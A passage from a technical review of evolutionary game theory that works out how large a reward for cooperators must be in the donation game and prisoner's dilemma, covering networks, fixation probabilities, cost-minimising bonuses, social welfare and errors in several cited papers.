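A payer who knows only how many contacts people have will therefore tend to overestimate the bonus needed if people spend most of their time with a few close ones. The calculation assumes that people learn from the same close contacts they play with. *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (2026) instead lets players learn from only some of the people they play with. The critical ratio then falls as the learning network becomes more uneven, whereas it usually rises with unevenness when players use one network with equally strong ties for both playing and learning.

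In Xiong and colleagues' model, a player's fitness also depends on how well her neighbours do. Giving their success a moderate positive weight lowers the critical ratio, while a slight negative weight raises it. Even one player whose fitness depends on her neighbours in this way can change the critical ratio for the whole population, and on a scale-free network her influence is roughly proportional to her number of neighbours.

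### Exceptions to the birth-death threshold

On regular networks, birth-death updating requires a reward slightly above c, and Allen, Lippner and Nowak left open whether any irregular network could need less. Chowdhury (2026), in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, proved that many can. If a network has at least six players and a path that visits each of them once, suitable tie strengths make selection favour cooperation at any b/c above 1, without a reward.

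The construction relies on players who are rarely replaced. Each passes her strategy to a small group of followers, who seldom pass anything back. The population then behaves like two competing groups, one of cooperators who earn b − c each and one of defectors who earn nothing, so the cooperative group has the advantage. A path of five players is too small for two such groups, and the critical ratio there cannot fall below 7, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.71.

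Getting close to a ratio of 1 requires some ties to be enormously stronger than others. In a numerical study cited by Chowdhury, no connected network of three to eight players with equally strong ties favoured cooperation under this rule. For an ordinary network and birth-death updating, c remains the sensible estimate of the threshold.

### Stronger selection and random changes

Allen and colleagues found by simulation that their formula was still accurate at a selection intensity where cooperating lowers a player's fitness by 2.5%. At higher intensities, cooperators and defectors can coexist instead of one replacing the other. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) show this in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* for death-birth updating on a 100 by 100 lattice, using Nowak and May's payoffs with T = 1.7. One strategy soon takes over at an intensity of 0.01, but at 0.1 both persist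 and the share of cooperators varies around a steady level. A bonus may then raise cooperation without making it complete, and a single critical ratio no longer describes the result.

No concise exact formula exists for such cases, so researchers rely on simulation. Even under weak selection, the largest population reported for an exact calculation has about 5,000 players, while a laptop can simulate a lattice of 160,000 players.

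The effect of uneven networks can also reverse. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* contrasts the weak-selection rule with earlier simulations in which the game alone determined fitness and uneven networks greatly increased cooperation. According to Chowdhury's summary, Svoboda and Chatterjee (2025) show in *Promoters of cooperation in evolutionary games* that, for any b/c above 1 and any fixed selection intensity, death-birth updating favours cooperation on certain specially built networks if they are large enough. Payoffs in that model are sums, which favours well-connected cooperators.

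Such advantages may not survive frequent random changes of strategy. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025) finds that uneven networks can favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when random changes are rare, but that cooperation loses on these networks at every selection intensity when the changes are frequent. A bonus below c leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, so for cooperation to win in that model under frequent changes, the bonus would have to be at least c.

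## How the long-run share of cooperators depends on the reward in a finite population

On a finite network, we can usually calculate only whether a reward gives a lone cooperator better odds than chance. If everyone meets everyone and players compare payoffs in pairs, we can also calculate how much of the time the population cooperates, for any fixed bonus, population size and selection intensity β. With a benefit b = 2, a cost c = 1 and β = 1, a population of 100 cooperates 90% of the time if the bonus is 1.04. A population of 10 needs a bonus of 1.47 to reach the same level, or 3.66 if β = 0.1.

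### Why cooperators trail by more than their cost

Duong and Han model N players who all play the donation game with one another. Each player's payoff is the average over these games, and players copy one another by pairwise comparison. Very rarely, a player changes strategy at random. Every cooperator receives the same bonus, written θ in the paper and μ here.

Suppose j players cooperate. A cooperator then meets j − 1 other cooperators, while a defector meets j. Their average payoffs are:

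- cooperator: b(j − 1)/(N − 1) − c + μ
- defector: bj/(N − 1)

The number of cooperators cancels when we subtract one from the other, so a cooperator's lead over a defector is always

g = μ − c − b/(N − 1).

Without a bonus, a cooperator's average payoff is c + b/(N − 1) lower than a defector's. If four of ten players cooperate, a cooperator receives gifts from three of her nine partners, while a defector receives gifts from four. With b = 2, the extra gift adds 2/9, or about 0.22, to the defector's average.

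| Players | Bonus at which both types earn the same (b = 2, c = 1) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 1.002 |

A reward equal to the cost of cooperating, c, makes a player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but it doesn't stop defection from spreading. If one player in a cooperative population defects, her payoff stays the same while everyone else loses the benefit she provided. She then earns more than they do, so they tend to copy her.

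The figure for five players is also the threshold per interaction for a lone cooperator on the square lattice, who has four partners as well.

Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008) show in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* that this kind of correction disappears if players also play against themselves. A cooperator would then receive her own gift, and both types would meet the same number of cooperators.

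### From copying to taking over

The number of cooperators changes only when a player compares herself with someone of the other type. A defector is as likely to look at a cooperator as a cooperator is to look at a defector, so only the copying probabilities matter. The defector switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βg)) and the cooperator with probability 1/(1 + e^(βg)). Losing a cooperator is therefore a times as likely as gaining one, where

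a = e^(−βg).

The chance of a takeover follows from this ratio, as *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* shows. Let φ_j be the chance that j cooperators eventually become N. The next change leads to j + 1 or j − 1 cooperators, so φ_j is a weighted average of the chances in those two states. Rearranging gives

φ_(j+1) − φ_j = a(φ_j − φ_(j−1)).

Each additional cooperator thus raises the chance of a takeover by a times as much as the previous one did. The chance is 0 with no cooperators and 1 with N, so the N increases must add up to 1. The first increase is the fixation probability of a lone cooperator:

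p_C = 1/(1 + a + a² + … + a^(N−1)).

A lone defector takes over if the other N − 1 players fail to win her back. Her fixation probability is therefore the last of the N increases, p_D = a^(N−1) × p_C. Dividing one by the other gives

p_C/p_D = e^(β(N−1)g) = exp[β(N − 1)(μ − c − b/(N − 1))].

With N = 10, β = 1 and no bonus, a lone cooperator takes over the population about once in 85,000 attempts, and a lone defector does so in 71% of attempts. With a bonus of 1.47, the cooperator takes over in 24% of attempts and the defector in 2.6%.

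For a starting group of j cooperators, the same method gives a takeover probability of (1 − a^j)/(1 − a^N). With that bonus, three cooperators in a population of ten take over in 57% of cases, and five do so in 77%. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* compares such formulas with 10,000 simulated runs for each starting number in a population of 20 and finds excellent agreement.

Duong and Han's separate formulas for the two fixation probabilities have the wrong sign in the exponents, so as printed they imply that a cooperator is less likely to take over as the reward rises. The general formula in their methods section is correct, as are their ratio of the two probabilities and the results derived from it.

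### The S-shaped curve

If random changes of strategy are rare, the population returns to full cooperation or full defection before the next one occurs. It then alternates between the two states, and in the long run it must leave each state as often as it enters it. Random changes are equally frequent in both states, so

(share of time cooperating) × p_D = (share of time defecting) × p_C.

Solving for the share of time cooperating gives

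share = p_C/(p_C + p_D) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(N−1)g)).

This is the formula for a single act of copying, with β multiplied by N − 1. The population therefore responds to a payoff lead far more reliably than any one player does. With β = 0.1 and a lead of 0.5, a player copies the higher earner with a probability of 51%, but a population of 100 spends 99% of its time in the state with the higher payoff.

The table shows the long-run share for b = 2 and c = 1.

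| Bonus | N = 10, β = 1 | N = 100, β = 1 | N = 10, β = 0.1 | N = 100, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 25% | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2% | under 0.1% | 41% | 10% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 45% | 45% |
| 1.1 | 25% | over 99.9% | 47% | 69% |
| 1.3 | 67% | over 99.9% | 52% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 92% | over 99.9% | 56% | 99% |
| 2 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 83% | over 99.9% |

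Each column follows an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% at a bonus of c + b/(N − 1). The curve is steepest there, and it becomes steeper as N or β increases. With β = 1, raising cooperation from 10% to 90% requires increasing the bonus by 0.49 for ten players but only 0.044 for 100. In an infinitely large population, the curve becomes a step at c, the sharp switch that a fixed bonus produces in the donation game.

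When the bonus is exactly c, the long-run share of cooperators is 1/(1 + e^(βb)), which is 12% for β = 1 and 45% for β = 0.1. This share does not depend on population size. The cooperators' disadvantage is b/(N − 1), which shrinks as the population grows, but the outcome also becomes more sensitive to any disadvantage, and the two effects cancel.

### The reward for a target share

We can also turn the formula around. To keep the population cooperating for a share ω of the time, the bonus must be at least

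μ = c + b/(N − 1) + ln(ω/(1 − ω))/(β(N − 1)).

The first term covers the cost of cooperating, and the second offsets the extra gift that defectors receive. The third gives cooperators the lead they need to win often enough to meet the target. This third term is zero for a target of 50% and grows as the target approaches 100%.

For ten players with b = 2, c = 1, β = 1 and a target of 90%, ln(0.9/0.1) is 2.197, so the bonus is

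1 + 2/9 + 2.197/9 = 1 + 0.22 + 0.24 = 1.47.

For 100 players, we divide by 99 instead of 9 and get a bonus of 1 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 1.04. With ten players and β = 0.1, the third term is ten times as large, and the bonus rises to 1 + 0.22 + 2.44 = 3.66.

| Target share | N = 10, β = 1 | N = 100, β = 1 | N = 10, β = 0.1 | N = 100, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| 90% | 1.47 | 1.04 | 3.66 | 1.24 |
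| 99% | 1.73 | 1.07 | 6.33 | 1.48 |
| 99.9% | 1.99 | 1.09 | 8.90 | 1.72 |

In a small population, noisy copying increases the reward needed to reach a high target for cooperation, because a few mistaken switches are enough to end cooperation. It reduces the reward needed for a low target. With ten players and β = 0.1, the population cooperates 25% of the time without any reward, so a payer who wants no more than that can pay nothing.

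Duong and Han write that the required reward increases with β for targets of at least 50%, and the later papers by Duong, Durbac and Han repeat this. This is backwards, because β is in the denominator of the third term. In their example of three players, with b = 1.8, c = 1 and a target of 70%, the reward is 2.32 at β = 1, but the formula gives 1.94 at β = 10.

The size of β also depends on the unit of payoff, since multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. For ten players with β = 0.1, the bonus needed for 90% cooperation is 3.66 times the cost when b = 2 and c = 1. When b = 20 and c = 10, the bonus is 14.7, or 1.47 times the cost. Higher stakes can therefore lower the required multiple of the cost, even if the ratio of b to c and the way players copy each other stay the same.

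### A share of time, not a mixture

When random changes are rare, the players almost always either all cooperate or all defect. A long-run share of 90% therefore means that the whole population is cooperating about 90% of the time, not that nine players out of ten cooperate at any given moment. A fixed bonus in this model produces long periods of each behaviour in turn, while a shared fund can produce a stable mixture.

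In a population of ten players with β = 1 and a bonus of 1.47, suppose one player a year changes strategy at random. A lone defector takes over in 2.6% of cases, so a cooperative period lasts about 38 years on average. A lone cooperator takes over in 24% of cases, so a period of defection lasts about four years. These durations give the 90% long-run share of cooperators.

If random changes were ten times rarer, both kinds of period would last ten times as long and the share would still be 90%. A payer who starts with a population of defectors and can fund rewards for only a few years should therefore consider p_C as well as the long-run share.

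### When random changes are frequent

*How small are small mutation rates?* (2011) shows that, for most games, the two-state calculation is a good approximation if fewer than one in N ln N updates is a random change, where N is the number of players. The limit is about one update in 23 for ten players, one in 460 for 100, and one in 92,000 for 10,000.

People may well exceed these limits. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* reports that many players changed strategy even when all four neighbours had made the same choice as they had, leaving no different strategy to copy. They did so less often as the experiment went on, but the rate remained substantial.

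Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006), in *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, show how the pattern changes in a donation game without a reward. In their model, players reproduce in proportion to fitness, and offspring sometimes switch strategy. If the game doesn't affect fitness, the population spends most of its time near the two uniform states when the switching rate is below 1/(N + 2), and in mixtures when it is above.

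With 50 players, the rate of switching is below this critical rate, and the population is most often all defectors, with a smaller peak at full cooperation. With 10,000 players, the critical rate is much lower, so the same rate of switching produces a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors. Cooperators make up about 14% of the population in the example with stronger selection, and about 47% when the game hardly affects fitness.

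Duong, Durbac and Han (2024), in *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation*, consider it infeasible to derive a closed formula for the share of cooperators when random strategy changes are frequent. We can still calculate the share numerically from the probabilities of gaining and losing a cooperator in Antal and colleagues' version of pairwise comparison, in which a player sometimes picks one of the two strategies at random. The table gives the average share of cooperators for 100 players with b = 2, c = 1 and β = 1.

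| Updates that are random choices | Bonus of 1.1 | Bonus of 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 87% | 13% |
| 10% | 58% | 42% |

Frequent random choices flatten the S-shaped curve, lowering cooperation when the bonus is large enough and raising it when the bonus is too small. The midpoint stays at 1.02. Antal and colleagues prove that neither the rate of random choice nor the selection intensity moves it, as long as copying depends only on payoff differences. At the midpoint, the two types earn the same in every mixture.

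The two-state formula can still be useful for predicting which strategy the majority follows. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) makes this argument for a different game. In the example with 1% random choices and a bonus of 1.1, cooperators are the majority about 98% of the time, although their average share is only 87%.

In a very large population, random choices also determine how large the bonus must be. Let m be the fraction of updates that are random choices and x the share of cooperators. The share is steady when copying adds cooperators as fast as random choices remove them:

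(1 − m) × x(1 − x) × (1 − a)/(1 + a) = m(2x − 1)/2.

Solving this for a, and then for the bonus, gives the following results for c = 1 and m = 1%.

| Target share | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.09 | 1.90 |
| 99% | 2.10 | 12.0 |

If players never chose at random, a bonus just above 1 would be enough for every target in the table. Random choices raise the bonus needed for 99% cooperation to more than twice the cost, even at β = 1, because new defectors switch back quickly only if cooperators earn much more than they do. No bonus can raise the share above about 99.5%, because even if players always copied the higher earner, some would have chosen defection at random since they last compared payoffs.

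### When the payoff gap varies

In the general prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator's disadvantage depends on how many others cooperate. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025) show that the ratio of fixation probabilities then depends on the average disadvantage over all mixtures, from one cooperator to N − 1. This is because a takeover has to pass through every mixture, and the effects of the payoff differences at each one multiply together.

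If we work out this average, the target-share formula keeps its form:

μ = C + B/(N − 1) + ln(ω/(1 − ω))/(β(N − 1)).

C replaces the cost c and is the average of the two gains from defecting, T − R and P − S. B replaces the benefit b and is the average of the two gains from having a partner who cooperates instead of defecting, R − S for a cooperator and T − P for a defector. In the donation game, C = c and B = b.

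The B/(N − 1) term can change which strategy is more common even without a reward. Antal and colleagues give an example of a snowdrift game that corresponds to T = 11, R = 10, S = 3 and P = 1. Here C is −0.5 and B is 8.5, so the midpoint is at a bonus of zero when N = 18. Cooperators are more common on average in populations of 19 or more, and defectors in populations of 17 or fewer.

The average doesn't distinguish between two of the earlier prisoner's dilemmas, which a bonus between 1 and 2 turns into different games. The one with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 becomes a snowdrift game, and the one with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0 becomes a stag hunt. Both have C = 1.5 and B = 3.5, so the formula gives the same bonus for both, which is 2.13 for ten players, β = 1 and a target of 90%.

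| Ten players, bonus of 2.13 | T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | T = 5, R = 4, P = 2, S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's lead when she is alone | 0.69 | −0.20 |
| Cooperator's lead when one player defects | −0.20 | 0.69 |
| Chance that a lone cooperator takes over | 39% | 12% |
| Chance that a lone defector takes over | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Long-run share | 90% | 90% |

In the second game, the first cooperators are at a disadvantage, so both kinds of takeover happen about a third as often. The difference grows quickly with the size of the population. For 100 players, the formula gives a bonus of 1.56. At that bonus, cooperators in the second game earn more than defectors only once there are at least 48 of them, and a lone cooperator takes over about once in two million attempts. The population would cooperate 90% of the time in the very long run, but if it starts with everyone defecting, whoever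 pays the bonus may never see it cooperate. A lone cooperator earns more than the defectors only if the bonus exceeds 2.03.

In the first game, by contrast, with 100 players and a bonus of 1.56, copying moves the population towards a stable mixture with about 52 cooperators and keeps it there. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* reports that the time until one type takes over grows exponentially with population size in such games. The two-state calculation works only if random changes are even rarer than these takeovers. According to *How small are small mutation rates?*, fewer than one update in √N × e^N may be random, which is about one in 70,000 for ten players and less than one in 10^44 for 100. The stable mixture is therefore a better guide to the long-run share of cooperators than the 90% figure in all but the smallest populations.

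A shared fund causes the same difficulty, because the reward per head falls as the number of cooperators rises. An example is a fund of 19.5 per round for 100 players in the donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and β = 1. Averaged over all mixtures, the reward per head exactly offsets the cooperators' disadvantage of 1.02, so the two-state formula gives a share of 50%. But the reward ranges from 19.5 for a lone cooperator to 0.2 each for 99 cooperators. Copying brings the population to about 19 cooperators, who each receive 1.02, and it stays near that number instead of alternating between full cooperation and full defection.

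## What the reward costs, and the size that costs least

The smallest bonus that works can be expensive. Just above the threshold, cooperators have only a slight advantage, so cooperation spreads slowly and the payer must keep paying for longer. A larger bonus costs more per round but needs fewer rounds. Wang and colleagues find that the cheapest bonus is exactly twice the threshold under all four of their update rules. That factor depends on how they measure cost, and other measures give different answers.

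### Why twice the threshold

On a large regular network under weak selection, the share of cooperators x grows at the rate

A(μ − μ₀)x(1 − x),

where μ₀ is the threshold and A depends on the network, the update rule and the selection intensity. Doubling the amount by which the bonus exceeds the threshold halves the time needed.

In each round, the payer gives μ to each of the Nx cooperators for each of their k interactions, or kNxμ in total. Wang and colleagues square this amount, halve it and add it up over time until cooperation reaches a target below 100%.

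Consider the cost of raising the share by a small step dx. The step takes a time of dx/(A(μ − μ₀)x(1 − x)), so it costs

(kN)²/(2A) × x/(1 − x) × μ²/(μ − μ₀) × dx.

The bonus appears only in the factor μ²/(μ − μ₀). This factor's derivative is zero at the minimum, so 2μ(μ − μ₀) = μ², which gives μ = 2μ₀.

Since this holds at every value of x, the payer cannot save money by varying the bonus as cooperation spreads. Wang and colleagues prove the same result with optimal control theory. They add that a constant bonus saves on monitoring, although the payer must still notice when cooperation reaches the target.

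In Wang and colleagues' example, with b = 2, c = 1 and k = 4 neighbours, the bonus that costs least is 1 under death-birth updating, 1.33 under imitation and 2 under the other two rules. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma only if the bonus is below c, which requires b/c to be above k/2 for death-birth updating and above (k + 2)/2 for imitation. The example meets neither condition, although Wang and colleagues write that the game remains a prisoner's dilemma with this bonus under both rules.

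The example has 100 players, half of whom cooperate at the start. The target is 99% cooperators, and the selection intensity is 0.01. The table shows the results for death-birth updating, where the threshold is 0.5. Wang and colleagues report the squared costs, and the other columns follow from the same equations.

| Bonus | Time to reach 99% | Squared cost | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 689 | 23.1 million | 176,000 |
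| 1 | 345 | 20.5 million | 117,000 |
| 2 | 115 | 27.4 million | 78,000 |

The squared cost changes little near its minimum. Bonuses of 1.5 and 3 times the threshold each cost only 12.5% more than the minimum, but a bonus of 1.1 times the threshold costs three times the minimum. A payer who is unsure of the threshold should therefore err toward a larger bonus.

### Counting the money itself

When each round's spending is squared, a round that costs the payer 200 counts four times as much as one that costs her 100. This may suit a payer who has trouble raising large sums at once, but most budgets are based on total spending. The factor to minimise is then μ/(μ − μ₀), which keeps falling as the bonus rises, so a larger bonus always costs less in total, as the last column of the table shows.

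More generally, if the cost of a round is the amount spent raised to the power p, the cheapest bonus is p/(p − 1) times the threshold. It is 1.5 times the threshold for p = 3 and 3 times for p = 1.5, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1.

A larger bonus saves money only if payments stop once cooperation reaches the target. If they continue, the larger bonus costs more by any given date, because the payer gives more to at least as many people. If payments stop, cooperation declines again whenever the threshold is above zero, and if the bonus was twice the threshold, cooperation falls as fast as it rose.

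The saving also requires cooperation to spread faster and faster as the bonus grows. Under weak selection, the speed rises in proportion to μ − μ₀, but this cannot continue indefinitely, because a player can copy a better-paid neighbour with a probability of at most 100%. For pairwise comparison in a large population where everyone meets everyone, the money spent is proportional to

μ × (1 + e^(−β(μ − c)))/(1 − e^(−β(μ − c))).

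This expression has a minimum. With c = 1, the bonus that minimizes it is about 9.3 for β = 0.1, 2.7 for β = 1 and 1.33 for β = 10. The more reliably players copy higher earners, the closer this bonus is to the threshold.

On the square lattice, where players copy the best-paid neighbour, a larger bonus does not make cooperation spread faster. The diamond of cooperators that Jiménez and colleagues describe gains one layer per round at any bonus above the threshold, so the smallest sufficient bonus also costs the least.

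On a 100 by 100 lattice with b = 1 and c = 0.2, starting from one cooperator, a fixed bonus of just over 1.8 per cooperator per round converts everyone in 100 rounds. On average, half the players cooperate during those rounds, so the total paid is about 900,000. A shared fund must be just over 18,000 per round to convert the last defector. The payer hands out the whole fund every round, so the total over the same 100 rounds is 1.8 million.

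### When punishment costs less

Wang and colleagues also consider fining each defector μ per interaction. A fine changes the payoff gap by as much as a bonus of the same size, so the threshold and the cheapest amount are the same for fines as for rewards. In their model, the institution pays μ to impose each fine and does not keep the money.

Rewarding cooperators costs more when many players cooperate, while punishing defectors costs more when many defect. Punishment costs less in total if the share of cooperators at the start is larger than the share of defectors the payer will accept at the end. Cooperation spreads most slowly when either type is rare, because most players then seldom meet anyone of the other type to copy. The population therefore spends much of its time near the starting or final share of cooperators, whichever is closer to 0% or 100%.

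In the example, raising cooperation from 50% to 99% costs 117,000 with rewards but about 20,000 with fines. Raising it from 1% to 90% costs about half as much with rewards as with fines. The condition is the same whether the payer counts money or squared spending.

### The expected cost in a finite population

Duong and Han also calculate the expected cost in their model, where everyone meets everyone. The population starts with all players defecting or all cooperating, with equal probability, and then one player changes strategy at random. They add up the rewards paid until all players have the same strategy again. Each update costs iμ when there are i cooperators.

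The total depends on whether the bonus is above or below the break-even point c + b/(N − 1), where cooperators and defectors earn the same. In the table, H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1).

| Selection intensity | Bonus | Expected cost | For ten players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | Any | N²μH | 283μ |
| Very high | Below break-even | N²μ(H + 1/(N − 1))/2 | 147μ |
| Very high | At break-even | N²μH | 283μ |
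| Very high | Above break-even | N²μ(H + 1)/2 | 191μ |

With very high selection intensity, the cost is greatest near break-even, because neither type has an advantage and one takes longer to replace the other. The cost becomes infinite in Wang and colleagues' model, but not in a finite population, where chance eventually eliminates one type even when the two are equally matched.

At low selection intensity, the expected cost rises steadily with the bonus, so the smallest bonus that meets the target is the cheapest. Above a critical intensity, the cost rises with the bonus, falls when the bonus is just above break-even, and then rises again. Duong and Han prove that there is exactly one such dip in populations of up to 100. In this case, the payer has to compare the cost of the smallest sufficient bonus with that of the bonus at the bottom of the dip.

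The critical intensity equals a number that depends only on N, the number of players, divided by c + b/(N − 1). The numerator is 10.9 for three players, 6.6 for four, about 3.8 for ten and 3.15 for fifty. With ten players, b = 2 and c = 1, the critical intensity is about 3.1. At that intensity, a player has a 96% chance of copying someone who earned 1 more. The smallest sufficient bonus is therefore the cheapest by this measure unless players copy higher earners very reliably.

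The following table uses Duong and Han's formula for ten players with b = 2 and c = 1, at one intensity below the critical value and one above it.

| Bonus | Cost, β = 1 | Share of time cooperating, β = 1 | Cost, β = 10 | Share of time cooperating, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 265 | 12% | 163 | under 0.1% |
| 1.22 | 346 | 50% | 346 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 355 | 56% | 356 | 92% |
| 1.47 | 420 | 90% | 302 | over 99.9% |
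| 2 | 518 | 99.9% | 383 | over 99.9% |

With β = 10, reaching 90% cooperation requires a bonus of just under 1.25, at an expected cost of 357. Raising the bonus to 1.47 lowers the cost by 15% and brings cooperation close to 100%. Any bonus between 1.25 and about 1.86 costs less than the smallest one that reaches 90%.

For a low target, the smallest sufficient bonus can still be the cheapest above the critical intensity. In Duong and Han's example with three players, b = 1.8, c = 1 and β = 10, the bonus at the bottom of the dip costs 25.6. The smallest sufficient bonus costs less than that for a 25% target (23.6) but more for a 70% target (26.4).

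In a very large population, the expected cost is proportional to μ(1 + e^(−β|μ − c|)), and the critical intensity falls to 2/c. With c = 1 and β = 10, the cheapest bonus above the threshold is about 1.24, which costs about a third less than a bonus just above 1.

### Payments once everyone cooperates

Duong and Han's sum covers only the periods when the population is mixed. It leaves out the rewards paid while everyone cooperates, which are usually much larger. With ten players and a bonus of 1.47, rewarding everyone costs 14.7 per update. If one update in 1,000 is a random change, the payer spends about 14,700 between changes, compared with an expected cost of 302 for the mixed period.

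For β = 10, these payments can make the larger bonus more expensive than the smaller one. The smallest bonus that meets a 90% target costs about 12.5 per update while everyone cooperates, which is 90% of the time, so its long-run average cost is about 11.2. The bonus of 1.47 costs 14.7 per update almost all the time, so its average is about 30% higher. The larger bonus therefore saves money only if the payer can withhold the reward while everyone cooperates.

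Weighting the two starting points equally also distorts the long-run cost. If the population cooperates 90% of the time, about nine out of ten random changes start from full cooperation.

Duong and Han find that punishment is expected to cost less than reward when the bonus is above break-even, and more when it is below. Any target above 50% cooperation requires a bonus above break-even, so punishment costs less for such targets. For ten players with very high selection intensity, fines cost 147μ and rewards 191μ. Counting the periods of full cooperation makes the difference far larger, because everyone is rewarded and nobody is fined in those periods.

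### Counting what the players gain

A payer who also cares about the players can add up their payoffs and subtract the spending. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, call this difference social welfare and use it to choose the reward. The choice depends on the transfer efficiency, a, which is the payoff a cooperator gains for each unit the payer spends. (It is unrelated to the ratio a in the fixation formulas.) If a = 0.8, a cooperator gains 0.8 from a payment of 1, and the other 0.2 is lost, for example in administration.

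Each cooperator adds b − c to the population's total payoff. If the payer spends θ on each of i cooperators, welfare in that round is therefore

i × (b − c − (1 − a)θ).

When a = 1, the payment cancels out of total welfare because the cooperator gains exactly what the payer loses. When a is above 1, each extra unit spent creates more than one unit of payoff, so welfare eventually grows without limit as the payment rises. When a is below 1, the payer must weigh the gains from cooperation against the loss on each payment.

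Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, prove that the best payment in this last case is either zero or close to

(c + b/(N − 1))/a.

At this payment, cooperators and defectors earn the same. The gap between this payment and the best one shrinks at least as fast as 1/(aβ). For 100 players with b = 2, c = 1 and a = 0.8, the formula gives 1.28. In their calculations, the best payment is zero while β is low, then jumps at a critical value of β and quickly approaches 1.28.

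Welfare at this payment is positive only if c is less than b(Na − 1)/(N − 1), a condition that appears in the 2025 paper. In a large population this reduces to a > c/b, because the payer has to spend c/a to offset a cooperator's cost, and the benefit b must exceed that amount. With b = 2 and c = 1, more than half of each payment must reach the cooperator.

#### An error in the target-share formula

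The 2026 paper also gives the payment needed to keep the population cooperating for a share ω of the time, but its formula divides only the logarithmic term by a. Cooperators receive aθ, so the whole expression should be divided by a:

θ = [c + b/(N − 1) + ln(ω/(1 − ω))/(β(N − 1))]/a.

This version follows from the paper's own ratio of fixation probabilities. With 100 players, b = 2, c = 1, β = 1, a = 0.8 and a target of 90%, it gives a reward of 1.30. The printed formula gives 1.05, which raises a cooperator's payoff by only 0.84 and leaves the population defecting almost all the time.

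The 2025 paper has a related inconsistency. In its section on costs, θ is the amount the recipient gains, and the payer spends θ/a to provide it. In its section on welfare, θ is the amount the payer spends, and the recipient gains aθ.

#### Welfare when everyone cooperates

Both papers add up welfare only while the population is mixed, as Duong and Han do with cost. This matters more for welfare, because it excludes the periods when cooperation produces the most. With a = 1 and ten players, their measure is highest at a bonus that keeps the population cooperating only about 81% of the time, because a larger bonus ends the contests sooner and so leaves less time to count. Yet the population is better off when everyone cooperates, and a larger bonus wastes nothing when a = 1.

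For a = 0.8, the correction is smaller. With ten players, b = 2, c = 1 and β = 10, the formula gives a payment of 1.53. The papers' measure is highest at about 1.54, where the population cooperates about three quarters of the time. If random changes are rare and we include the periods of full cooperation and full defection, the best payment is about 1.60 and cooperation exceeds 99%. The formula is therefore a good starting point, but the best payment is slightly higher.

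Nguyen and colleagues also simulated 10,000 players on a square lattice. When the institution paid all cooperators in every round, lower payments gave higher welfare if a was at most 1, and higher payments gave higher welfare if a was above 1. When it paid only while cooperation was below a set level, the payment size that cost least often differed from the one that gave the highest welfare.

#### Reward against punishment

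Punishment does worse on welfare than on cost, because a fine uses up the payer's money and also reduces a player's payoff. In the 2026 paper, Nguyen and colleagues compare rewards and fines that change the payoff gap by the same amount. If both are equally efficient, rewards give at least as much welfare at every size as long as

a ≥ (N − 2)/(N + 2(N − 1)H).

This minimum is only 0.13 for ten players and 0.09 for 100. Fines can give higher welfare than rewards if they are much more efficient. In an example with 100 players, b = 5, c = 0.2 and a reward efficiency of 0.3, rewards are better at every size when the efficiency of fines is 0.45, but fines are better over an intermediate range of sizes when it is 0.6.

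This comparison again leaves out full cooperation, where no one is fined but rewards are still paid. With a = 0.8 and a payment of 1.28, rewards lose about 0.26 per player in every round of full cooperation. If random changes are rare, these losses outweigh the damage from occasional fines, so punishment gives higher long-run welfare whenever a is below 1.

### Rewards that the players pay for

The payer can also recover the cost by taxing the players. If everyone pays the same tax, the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors does not change, so the reward needed stays the same. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, a bonus of μ for a share x of players requires a tax of xμ each. A defector then earns x(b − μ), and a cooperator earns μ − c more. With μ between c and b, everyone does better than under full defection at every stage. Once everyone cooperates, each player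 pays μ in tax and gets μ back.

Collecting the tax is itself a dilemma, because each player would rather leave it to the others. A tax-funded reward therefore needs an authority that can make defectors pay.

Lugo and Jimenez (2005), in *Incentives to Cooperate in Network Formation*, studied taxes and subsidies in a prisoner's dilemma on networks. Players copy the neighbour with the highest payoff and, in some versions of the model, can also change whom they are linked to. With the tax and subsidy, the population no longer needed a large initial share of cooperators to reach high cooperation. Once enough players cooperated, the scheme had little effect on the overall structure of the network, so Lugo and Jimenez suggest that a short period of taxation could be enough.

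*Should the government reward cooperation?* (Schweitzer, Verginer and Vaccario, 2021) also finds that taxes can eventually be low. In one version of its model, players compare the current earnings of cooperators and defectors across the whole population, and the bonus needed falls as cooperation spreads, until the government no longer has to pay one. The bonus needed cannot fall this way in a donation game where everyone meets everyone, because the gap between defectors' and cooperators' payoffs is the same whatever the share of cooperators.

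#### When cooperators reward one another

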